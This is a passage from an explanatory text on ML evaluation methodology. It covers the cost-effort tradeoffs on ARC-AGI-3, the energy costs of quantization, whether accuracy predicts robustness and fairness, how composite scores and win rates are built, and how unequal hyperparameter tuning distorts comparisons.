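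Running a model at a higher effort setting does not always cost more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and total cost for one model at six effort settings and with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

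| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost (nearest $100) | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
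| Max | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |

A single model's scores range from 17.5% to 99.9%. With the standard harness, running the model without reasoning cost nearly twice as much as running it at max effort and produced a much lower score, probably because a model that doesn't understand a game keeps making useless moves, each of which adds to the cost. Only two of the twelve combinations, Provider Adapter at high and at max effort, are on the Pareto frontier. The Provider Adapter scores are so close together that a second run might easily change which of its settings are on the frontier.

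François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that testers can use different settings for different companies' models if they clearly report the settings and the cost. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to November 2026, gives scores without costs. Ten entries tie at 98.5% on the oldest test, ARC-AGI-1, so cost is one of the few things that could still distinguish them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 contest with tight limits on computation scored 24% on the next test, ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on the same test, but the list doesn't show its cost per task.

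Even the cost of a human player depends on what one counts. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It estimates that the electricity to power a brain during one attempt would cost 0.067 cents, about 19,000 times less.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies worried about their AI bills are moving to cheaper models. Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo. Amazon (2026) calls it one of the lowest-cost models available and reports that it solved 65.4% of a set of software tasks from the company's own businesses, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) mentions tradeoffs in performance and licensing.

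If Ergo is cheaper, neither model is better on both cost and score for these tasks, and the right choice depends mostly on what happens when a model fails. Suppose Ergo costs $1 per task and Opus costs $10.

- If tests catch every failure, a company can try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. The average cost is $1 + 0.346 × $10 = $4.46, less than half the price of using Opus for everything, and the company solves at least as many tasks.
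- If nobody notices failures until they do damage, Opus prevents about 20 more of them per 100 tasks, for an extra $900. It is then the cheaper model if an unnoticed failure costs more than about $45.

The gap also depends on the benchmark. In Amazon's own results, Ergo scores 74.2% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 71.3% for Opus 5.5, but only 21.3% on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 61.2% for Opus. If Ergo was also cheaper on DeepSWE, it is better there on both score and cost, but a laboratory that used it for scientific work would lose almost two thirds of the solutions it would get from Opus.

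### Lower precision, higher energy use

Testing models also costs money, and developers repeat the tests many times. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, checked whether common ways of making tests cheaper save energy without changing the results. They ran three models on about 2,000 questions from BBQ, the bias test from the previous section, and about 2,000 from a version with pictures. They measured the energy used with a meter built into the graphics chip.

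Storing a model's weights in 8 bits each instead of 16 is a common way to halve the memory they take up, but it can increase energy use. In all six combinations of model and test, accuracy stayed within 0.75 points of the original, while energy use rose to between 1.79 and 4.26 times the original.

In the worst case, the 16-bit test took 53 minutes and used 0.181 kilowatt-hours, an average of about 204 watts. The 8-bit test drew only about 106 watts but used more energy because it ran for more than seven hours. The software that handled the 8-bit weights probably spent much of that time converting numbers between formats.

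Larger batches, where the chip processes several questions at once, changed accuracy by at most 0.35 points and saved energy in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the test ran 23% faster but used 15% more energy because the chip drew about 50% more power. A mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time used more energy than either of the two ordinary models, which have 7 and 12 billion. Shortening the test saved energy most predictably, since energy use fell almost in proportion to the number of questions. However, the results of very short tests depended more on which questions remained.

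These figures come from one type of chip and one software library, and the 8-bit tests handled one question at a time. Another chip or library might well save energy with 8-bit weights. The experiment is strong evidence only that researchers have to measure energy use, because they can't work it out from the precision, the running time or the number of active parameters.

### Comparing costs from different sources

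Time and energy figures are hard to transfer from one kind of hardware to another. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, so a company that runs the model on other hardware may not get the advertised savings. Batch size also affects these figures. A provider with thousands of simultaneous users can fill large batches and spread its costs, while a hospital that runs the same model for a few doctors can't.

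Prices change even when the model and hardware stay the same. Artificial Analysis calculates that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort, but would have cost about $5.16 if Anthropic had not cut its charge for rereading stored text. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write and providers charge for) so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. Token counts don't replace prices, because a token from one model can cost many times as much as one from another. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found very different frontiers for tokens and for dollars.

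Studies also differ in which costs they count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises counting everything from the moment a task arrives, including failed calls, retries and abandoned attempts. A benchmark's format can also distort costs. NovelQA, which tests models on questions about whole novels, asks all the questions about a book at once, so the model reads the book only once. Real users ask one question at a time, and the model may have to reread the book for each. Kapoor and colleagues compared reading the whole book with looking up only the relevant passages, which is about equally accurate. Looking up passages costs half as much on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much in realistic use.

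MLPerf, an industry benchmark for the speed of machine-learning hardware and software, fixes as many conditions as possible so that entries can be compared. For training, it sets the model and the target accuracy, and measures how long each entry takes to reach that target. For trained models, it has separate tests for work that can wait and for requests that need a quick answer, and entrants can also submit the power consumption of the whole machine. The results are comparable only for the chosen task. Dehghani and colleagues warn that a method that reaches the target twice as fast might be slower with another model, or might never reach a slightly higher target.

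The AI Energy Score, which the company Hugging Face and its partners launched in 2025, rates the energy efficiency of models from one to five stars for each kind of task. All models are run on the same type of Nvidia chip. Outsiders can't run the test on a model whose weights are secret, so closed commercial models can be rated only if their makers take part.

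## Whether one number can summarise several qualities

A leaderboard doesn't necessarily need separate columns for accuracy, robustness, fairness and cost, even though these are different qualities. One defence of the single number is that accuracy is a good enough proxy for the rest. Another is that testers can measure every quality and combine the results into a composite score.

### Accuracy as a proxy

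The proxy defence rests on four premises.

1. More accurate systems also tend to be better in other ways, for example more robust.
2. This is true even among close competitors, which are the systems people actually choose between.
3. It stays true after researchers have spent years pushing accuracy up.
4. Users mainly need to know which system is best, and the exact level of each score matters less.
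5. So someone who picks the most accurate system will usually get the best one overall.

Each premise can fail separately. For example, if accuracy correlated with robustness only when very good systems were compared with very bad ones, readers could still use a leaderboard to rule out the bad systems, but not to choose among the top five.

### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether a decade of competition had made ImageNet scores meaningless. They built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, called ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions.

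| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy on the new photographs fell by about 11 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to roughly five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed. A different model came first, but the top models' scores were so close that the difference was well within the margin of error (about ±0.9 points).

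An obvious suspicion is that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images. In that case the later models, which had gone through more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. The new accuracies follow the line

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the slope was 1.69. The likelier cause of the drop is that the new photographs are a little harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, they could reproduce the original scores almost exactly.

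This is good evidence for the third premise, at least against the simplest kind of gaming. It also shows why defenders of the single number prefer to talk about rank. Anyone who treated 82.9% as a forecast would have been wrong by more than ten points, even though the photographs came from the same website and years.

### Accuracy on the line

ImageNetV2 differs only slightly from ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked at larger changes, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on the ordinary test against its accuracy under a distribution shift. Both axes use the probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that a straight line accounts for.

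| Ordinary test | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places (pre-trained models) | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places (models trained from scratch) | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

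The models on the best-fitting lines include very different designs, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose the task is to tell two classes apart from $d$ measurements. The class averages lie at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and a linear classifier looks along a direction $\theta$ of length 1. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply the signal by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and push the class averages a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Then

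$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

With many measurements, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, so the last term nearly vanishes. This leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 95% falls to about 88%.

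The derivation also shows that the line depends on the shift being unrelated to how the models work. An attacker chooses $\Delta$ after studying the model, so the last term can be large, and ordinary accuracy is then a poor predictor of resistance to attack.

Models can also depart from the line under natural shifts. In Camelyon17, a network has to find tumours in tissue images. The shifted test uses images from a hospital that contributed no training data and stains and scans its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to about 95%, so a hospital choosing by the ordinary test score could have ended up with a model at either extreme.

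### When more accuracy means less robustness

In some cases, a model with a higher test score performs worse in use. Suppose cows mostly stand on grass in the training and test photographs, but on sand where the system will work. The more a network relies on the background to recognise cows, the better it does on the test and the worse it does in use.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training went with slightly higher ordinary accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. They also found inverse relationships of varying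 strength in four of five other datasets.

The paper also plausibly explains why earlier studies missed this. The downward slope disappeared when only the models trained for ten passes were plotted, with all ten networks on one graph. A study that keeps only the checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy also discards the models that do best under shift.

The effect needs some qualification because ordinary accuracy varied little among these models. The clearest downward slopes on Camelyon17 also came from a training method that most developers don't use, which pushes models to rely on different clues.

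Other studies have produced the reversal on purpose. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause it. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of 1,000 correctly labelled pictures on which many standard models get worse as they improve on CIFAR-10. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these pictures falls by about 20 points. However, the researchers picked the pictures to have this property, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

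The evidence indicates that the first premise tends to hold for natural shifts, but nobody can reliably predict the exceptions. Evidence for the third premise is mixed. Years of tuning models on ImageNet did not make its ranking of them unreliable, but training one network for longer on images from the same hospitals can make it perform worse at a new hospital.

### Close competitors

A very high $R^2$ between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift can still be little help in choosing between two leading models. Suppose a model's accuracy under shift is its ordinary accuracy minus ten points, plus random variation with a standard deviation of one point. Across models whose ordinary accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points, $R^2$ is $100/101$, or 0.99. Among the leaders, whose ordinary accuracies might have a standard deviation of only half a point, it is $0.25/1.25$, or 0.2.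 $R^2$ is lower among the leaders because their ordinary accuracies vary much less, while the random variation stays the same size.

Under the same assumptions, a model that is ten points ahead on the ordinary test is practically certain to be ahead under shift as well, but a model that is half a point ahead has only about a 64% chance. This is why the identically trained ResNet copies discussed under robustness could tie on ImageNet and still differ so much on pixelated images.

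Fairness across groups or subjects is also hard to capture in one number. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares programs that detect fake news in nine subject areas on the Chinese network Weibo. Two of them, DAMMFND and EGMD, average 91.58% and 91.63%, a gap too small to justify choosing one over the other. In their worst subjects they score 86.96% and 89.66%. A third program averages 88.65% but ranges from 97.37% on military news to 75.00% on science. EGMD's 2.7-point advantage may be unreliable, because EGMD is the paper's own method and the lowest of nine scores is a noisy figure. Noise is less likely to explain the third program's 22-point range.

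The second premise is therefore the weakest part of the proxy defence, because the top entries on a leaderboard often differ by only tenths of a point.

### How seven qualities relate in language models

The image studies mostly compare accuracy on one dataset with accuracy on others. HELM, the suite of language-model tests, allows a broader comparison because it measures several qualities on the same tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports how each of the other qualities relates to accuracy across 30 models.

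| Quality | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Robustness (for example, to typing errors) | Strongly positive |
| Fairness (for example, when the dialect changes) | Strongly positive |
| Calibration (whether confidence matches success) | Good on some tasks, bad on others |
| Gender bias in generated text | More accurate models are somewhat more biased |
| Toxic language | Close to none |
| Efficiency | Weak |

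Liang and colleagues think the first two rows partly reflect how HELM measures these qualities, which would make them weaker support for the proxy defence than they appear. HELM's robustness score is the model's accuracy on the worst of several altered versions of each question. A model that can't answer the original will rarely answer the altered versions, so the robustness score partly measures accuracy.

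A strong correlation between models' accuracy with and without typing errors can be misleading. For example, three hypothetical models might have accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90%, and keep 95%, 90% and 80% of that accuracy when the input contains typing errors. Their scores with typing errors would then be 28.5%, 54% and 72%. These scores correlate almost perfectly with the original accuracies, even though the most accurate model loses the largest share of its accuracy.

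The correlation also has large exceptions. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories. But its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when HELM altered the questions.

The fairness row has a similar weakness because it is based on artificial changes to the questions. On HELM texts that came with real information about the writer, all the models generally did worse for some groups. Meta's OPT, the best model at predicting tweets, scored 1.5 bits per byte on tweets in white Americans' English and 2.1 on tweets in African American English (lower is better).

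Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is the least predictable quality in the table. On OpenBookQA, a test of common sense and elementary science, more accurate models are also better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, another common-sense test, more accurate models are worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. A user who needs a model's confidence to be reliable would have to check calibration on a task very close to the intended one.

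Liang and colleagues found no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency, so a model's accuracy rank is almost no help in predicting its efficiency. Within one developer's family of models, larger versions were more accurate but less efficient. This pattern did not hold across families. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic was among the three most accurate, close behind TNLG v2, which is ten times as large. For any given task, only some of the 30 models were on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and efficiency, and an accuracy ranking can't identify them.

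The models HELM tested in 2022 ranged from very weak to very strong, which inflates the correlations for the reason given above. Today's leading models are probably much closer in ability, so accuracy is likely to be a poorer guide to their differences than HELM's figures suggest.

### When the metrics agree

On some benchmarks, one metric is enough. *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepResearch Bench, which scores AI-written research reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following, and also gives an overall score. The model rankings on any two of these five metrics correlate at between 0.92 and 0.99, so a reader could guess the other rankings from readability alone.

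Some of this agreement is automatic, since the overall score summarises the other four and appears in four of the ten pairs. If the same judge marks all four qualities, a good general impression of a report can also raise every mark. High correlations could mean that good models write reports that are good in every way, or that the judge can't tell the four qualities apart.

Lin and colleagues compared rankings for 85 metrics from 15 benchmark configurations and found that weak and even negative correlations between metrics were common. They present DeepResearch Bench, which was not among the 15, as the exception. The metrics on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, are efficiency, smoothness, success rate and a driving score. Only one of the six pairs of metrics has a correlation of at least 0.85, the level that Lin and colleagues count as high. They take this threshold from a government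 report on stormwater. LiveIdea-Full4 tests scientific ideas for four qualities, and none of its six pairs reaches the threshold.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether questions chosen using one metric also reproduce the scores on other metrics. They used five published methods that shorten a benchmark by choosing a small set of questions that reproduces the full score. When the methods kept 20% of the questions, they did worse than random selection in 70.5% to 97.7% of the comparisons. On DeepResearch Bench, it hardly mattered which metric was used to choose the questions. A tester can therefore drop a metric safely only after measuring it on enough systems to know that it agrees with the others.

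### Rankings as the main product

Hardt defends the single number on narrower grounds. His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls rankings, as opposed to scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Besides the evidence from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, he cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures built to match ImageNet in size but differ from it in as many other ways as possible. Its makers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

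For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues tested finished models on new photographs, while the ImageNot test was to train models on entirely new data. The ImageNot result is more relevant to a researcher deciding which design to build on, because that researcher will also be training on new data. The level of the score matters little for this decision, since it will change anyway.

The fourth premise is therefore sound for research but much weaker for practical use. The top-ranked system may still not be accurate enough to trust, as in the earlier example of someone about to eat a wild mushroom. Hardt's evidence also concerns accuracy on other data, so it doesn't support using accuracy as a stand-in for fairness or cost. Hardt himself says the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to language-model suites that combine many tasks. One reason is that each model has learned from different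 text, and another is that a suite needs a rule for combining its results.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. If $x_{ik}$ is the result of system $i$ on quality $k$, its composite score is

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k x_{ik}$$

where the weights $w_k$ say how much each quality counts. An ordinary average over tasks is the special case with equal weights. Dynascore, which researchers at Facebook and their colleagues introduced in 2021, converts speed, memory use, robustness and fairness into units of accuracy before adding them up, and lets users change the weights.

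The conversion rate between qualities largely decides which system scores higher. Averaged over clean recordings, street noise and foreign accents, the two speech recognisers from the start have accuracies of 86.3% (A) and 72.7% (B), but A costs 0.3 cents more per command. A has the higher composite score if a tenth of a cent counts for less than about 4.6 points of accuracy, and B does if it counts for more. The measurements are the same either way, and further testing could not settle which rate is right.

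A weighted sum can also fail to rank a good option first, whatever the weights. In the earlier example of the Pareto frontier, one system solved 80% of 100 tasks for $10 and another solved 78% for $1. A system that solves 78.5% for $6 is also on the frontier, but it never ranks first, however much a percentage point is worth in dollars. It beats the $1 system only if a point is worth more than $10, and the $10 system only if a point is worth less than $2.67. Yet it is the most accurate system a buyer with $7 can afford if they have to use one system for everything.

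Even an average of plain accuracies implicitly weights the tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024) show this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by adding wrong labels to a task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Model Y | 70% | 75% | 72.5% |
| Model X, with half of task 1's labels random | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Model Y, with half of task 1's labels random | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |

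Random labels pull every score on task 1 towards 50%. X still leads on that task and Y on the other, but Y now has the better average, because the random labels halved the gap on task 1 and so halved that task's influence on the average. A task on which scores naturally lie close together also has little influence, however important it is.

### Win rates and the models that shouldn't matter

HELM avoids the problem of scale by counting wins. A model's mean win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, taken over all tasks and all other models:

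$$W_i = \frac{1}{n(m-1)} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j \text{ on task } k\,]$$

for $n$ tasks and $m$ models. It makes no difference whether a win is by one point or by thirty, so a task with widely spread scores can't dominate.

A model's win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins, averaged across tasks, depends on which other models are included. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, and model A beats model B on the first two but loses on the third. With only these two models, A has a win rate of 0.67 and B has 0.33. Then someone adds models C and D, which both score below A and B on the first two tasks and between them on the third. A's win rate stays at 0.67, but B's rises to 0.78, so B now ranks above A although neither model's task scores have changed.

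| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Comparisons won | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 4th | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
| B | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 4 of 9 | 0.44 |
| D | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on two tasks out of three.

This result is defensible because the new models provide a rough scale for judging A's performance on task 3, where it ranks behind all the others rather than just second. But that scale depends on which models are entered. B's developer could produce the same change by submitting two weak variants of its own model.

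### Arrow's theorem

This weakness is not peculiar to win rates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every method of combining voters' rankings has some defect of this kind. Zhang and Hardt translate the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They list four conditions that one would like a combined ranking to meet:

- It works for any combination of task rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.
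- If every task puts X above Y, then so does the combined ranking.
- No single task decides the result regardless of the others.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order X and Y, so other models make no difference.

No rule that uses only rankings can meet all four. The mean win rate violates the last one.

Comparing each pair of models separately, and ranking the one that wins on more tasks first, prevents other models from affecting the result. A nine-task example from Zhang and Hardt shows a problem with this method.

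| Tasks | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | P | Q | R |
| 5 to 7 | Q | R | P |
| 8 and 9 | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on six of the nine tasks, and Q beats R on seven, but R beats P on five. These comparisons form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking.

The theorem is only a limited argument against composite scores. It doesn't cover averages, which use the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. But averaging avoids the contradiction only by treating a point on one task as worth as much as a point on another, which brings back the problem of weights. The theorem also shows only that the contradiction arises for some set of task rankings. If all the tasks rank the models in nearly the same order, any sensible rule gives nearly the same result.

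### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how severe the problem is in real benchmarks. They gave each benchmark a diversity score, from 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically to 1 if the rankings look random. Then they searched for the change that would most disrupt the overall ranking without altering the order of the models on any task. They put random labels in some tasks for benchmarks that average scores, and added weaker models for benchmarks that use win rates.

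| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of model pairs that swap places | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the ranking |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% of the ranking |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the ranking |

The Open LLM Leaderboard mixes common-sense questions, mathematics and science, while the tasks in GLUE resemble one another. Across the seven benchmarks that use averages, together with some artificial benchmarks, the correlation between task diversity and the share of swapped pairs was 0.96. For the eleven that use win rates, it was 0.61. In more than half of those eleven, adding weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the leaders' ranking.

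These are worst cases that an algorithm searched for. Some of the changes replace up to 99% of a task's labels with random ones, which no benchmark maker would do by accident. When every task kept at least half of its labels, about 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard swapped places. The artificial benchmarks, including one with identical tasks and one with random scores, sit at the extremes of the graph and probably strengthen the correlation.

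Despite these objections, people build suites to cover different tasks, and the more the tasks differ, the more the combined ranking depends on the rule for combining them. This instability arises partly because there may be no overall order if some models are better at mathematics and others at common sense.

### Publishing the frontier instead

A benchmark can avoid weights by listing the Pareto frontier. This works well for two qualities, such as accuracy and cost, but the list grows quickly as qualities are added.

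The frontier, meaning the systems that no other system beats on every quality, narrows the choice less as more qualities are measured. If the qualities are unrelated, an average of four out of 30 systems are on the frontier with two qualities, about nine with three, and about 26 with seven. HELM compares 30 models on seven qualities. Real qualities overlap, so its actual frontier would be shorter, but a buyer could still be able to rule out very few models.

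### Whose weights?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that people who use models should set the weights. They borrow the economist's idea of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product, and treat a leaderboard as if it were a customer whose utility depends only on a model's rank. This customer differs from a real one in two ways:

- A better score counts for nothing unless the model overtakes another. For a real user, any improvement can be worth something.
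- Running the model is free. A real user has to pay for chips and electricity and wait for the answer.

In their example, a simple word-counting method gets 78% on a task, an older neural network gets 81% and a large modern one gets 92%. A lightweight model that gets 85% might suit someone who writes phone software, but it would never top the leaderboard, so researchers have little reason to build it. On SNLI, a benchmark for comparing sentences, most entries were large models that scored above 85%. The SNLI leaderboard lists each model's size but doesn't use it in the ranking.

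Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that this incentive isn't the only one. Researchers have built more efficient models because people want them. ELECTRA, for example, can train up to several hundred times faster than comparable language models, with similar results on GLUE.

No single weighting of a model's qualities suits every user. An online game programmer cares about delay, while a researcher whose reviewers expect a record score cares about accuracy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore want leaderboards to require each model's size, speed and energy use to be reported, and to let each visitor adjust the weights and filter out models that are too large. They also suggest reporting accuracy for the worst-off group.

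Users may not know how much weight they give each quality, but researchers can estimate it. They can ask what people would pay to cut a model's delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds. They can also record which models people choose, although companies rarely publish such data and people often choose without full information.

The strongest objection to this proposal is that a field needs a common target. If everyone has a private leaderboard, any developer can find weights that rank its own model first, and nobody clearly wins or loses. Competition for one public ranking did drive progress in the ImageNet years. But a benchmark can keep a default ranking for that purpose and also publish the figures behind it, so the objection is a stronger argument against abolishing the single number than against supplementing it.

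The person who chooses a system is often not the one who suffers from its mistakes. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that users value equal treatment of all groups, but a company could give accuracy for a small minority zero weight and lose hardly any sales. For qualities like this, a minimum standard makes more sense than a weight, because extra accuracy elsewhere or a lower price can't make up for failing it. Buyers can then apply their own weights to the systems that pass.

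## Unequal hyperparameter tuning

Few researchers give every training method they compare the same tuning budget, which weakens the comparison. Someone who proposes a new method may spend months adjusting it, then run the baseline a few times with settings from an old paper.

Unequal tuning effort can make one method appear better than another when they are equally good. Suppose two methods are identical, and each training run with randomly chosen hyperparameters gives a score from a normal distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of two percentage points.

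| Number of trials | Expected score of the best trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.3% |
| 10 | 83.1% |
| 50 | 84.5% |
| 500 | 86.1% |

If one method gets 50 trials and the other gets 5, the first leads by about 2.2 points on average. It also wins 10 out of 11 comparisons, because each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to the first method.

### The expected maximum

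Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose that papers report the expected best validation score for every tuning budget, and not only the best score at the end. The best of $n$ independent trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ trials are at most $v$. If a single trial has probability $P(V \le v)$ of scoring at most $v$, the best of $n$ therefore has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. This leads to the estimate

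$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\big)$$

where $V_n^*$ is the best of $n$ scores, the sum runs over the scores that the researcher observed, and $\hat{P}$ is the share of observed trials that meet the condition. It requires no extra training, since the researcher has already run the trials.

Suppose four trials scored 70%, 72%, 74% and 80%. For a budget of two trials, the formula gives these scores weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best score is 76%.

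This estimate is slightly too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula underestimates the expected maximum on average for any budget above one trial, because it allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. Averaging the better score from each of the six possible pairs of different trials gives 76.7%. The error grows as the budget approaches the number of trials. For a budget of four, the formula gives 78.0%, although the best of the four trials scored 80%.

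In a simulation based on real results for two text classifiers, with 25 trials available, this error reversed the classifiers' ranking at budgets of 20 to 25 trials. Tang and colleagues also found that a common way of computing 95% confidence intervals for the expected maximum produced intervals that contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20. The curve is more reliable at budgets well below the number of trials used to estimate it.

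The tuning budget can change which method scores best. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network on classifying sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below about 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher expected accuracy with larger budgets. They also compared three ways of representing word meanings in a network. Simple word vectors did best with less than two hours of computation, ELMo, a pre-trained language model, did best with its weights frozen when given between six hours and a day, and training ELMo's weights as well did best with ten days. An earlier paper had recommended freezing the weights, but that was best only with the middle budget.

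Readers could account for unequal tuning budgets if papers reported them. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the search ranges.

### LoRA and nine variants

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to adapt a language model to a new task. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves them fixed and trains a small correction to selected layers. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the corrected layer computes

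$$h = Wx + \gamma BAx$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants, some with large reported gains. The DoRA paper reported a gain of 37.2% on common-sense questions, and the LoFT paper reported a further 40.0% over DoRA.

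*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined how 64 papers on such variants had tuned their methods. Forty-six of them reported results for a single fixed learning rate, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

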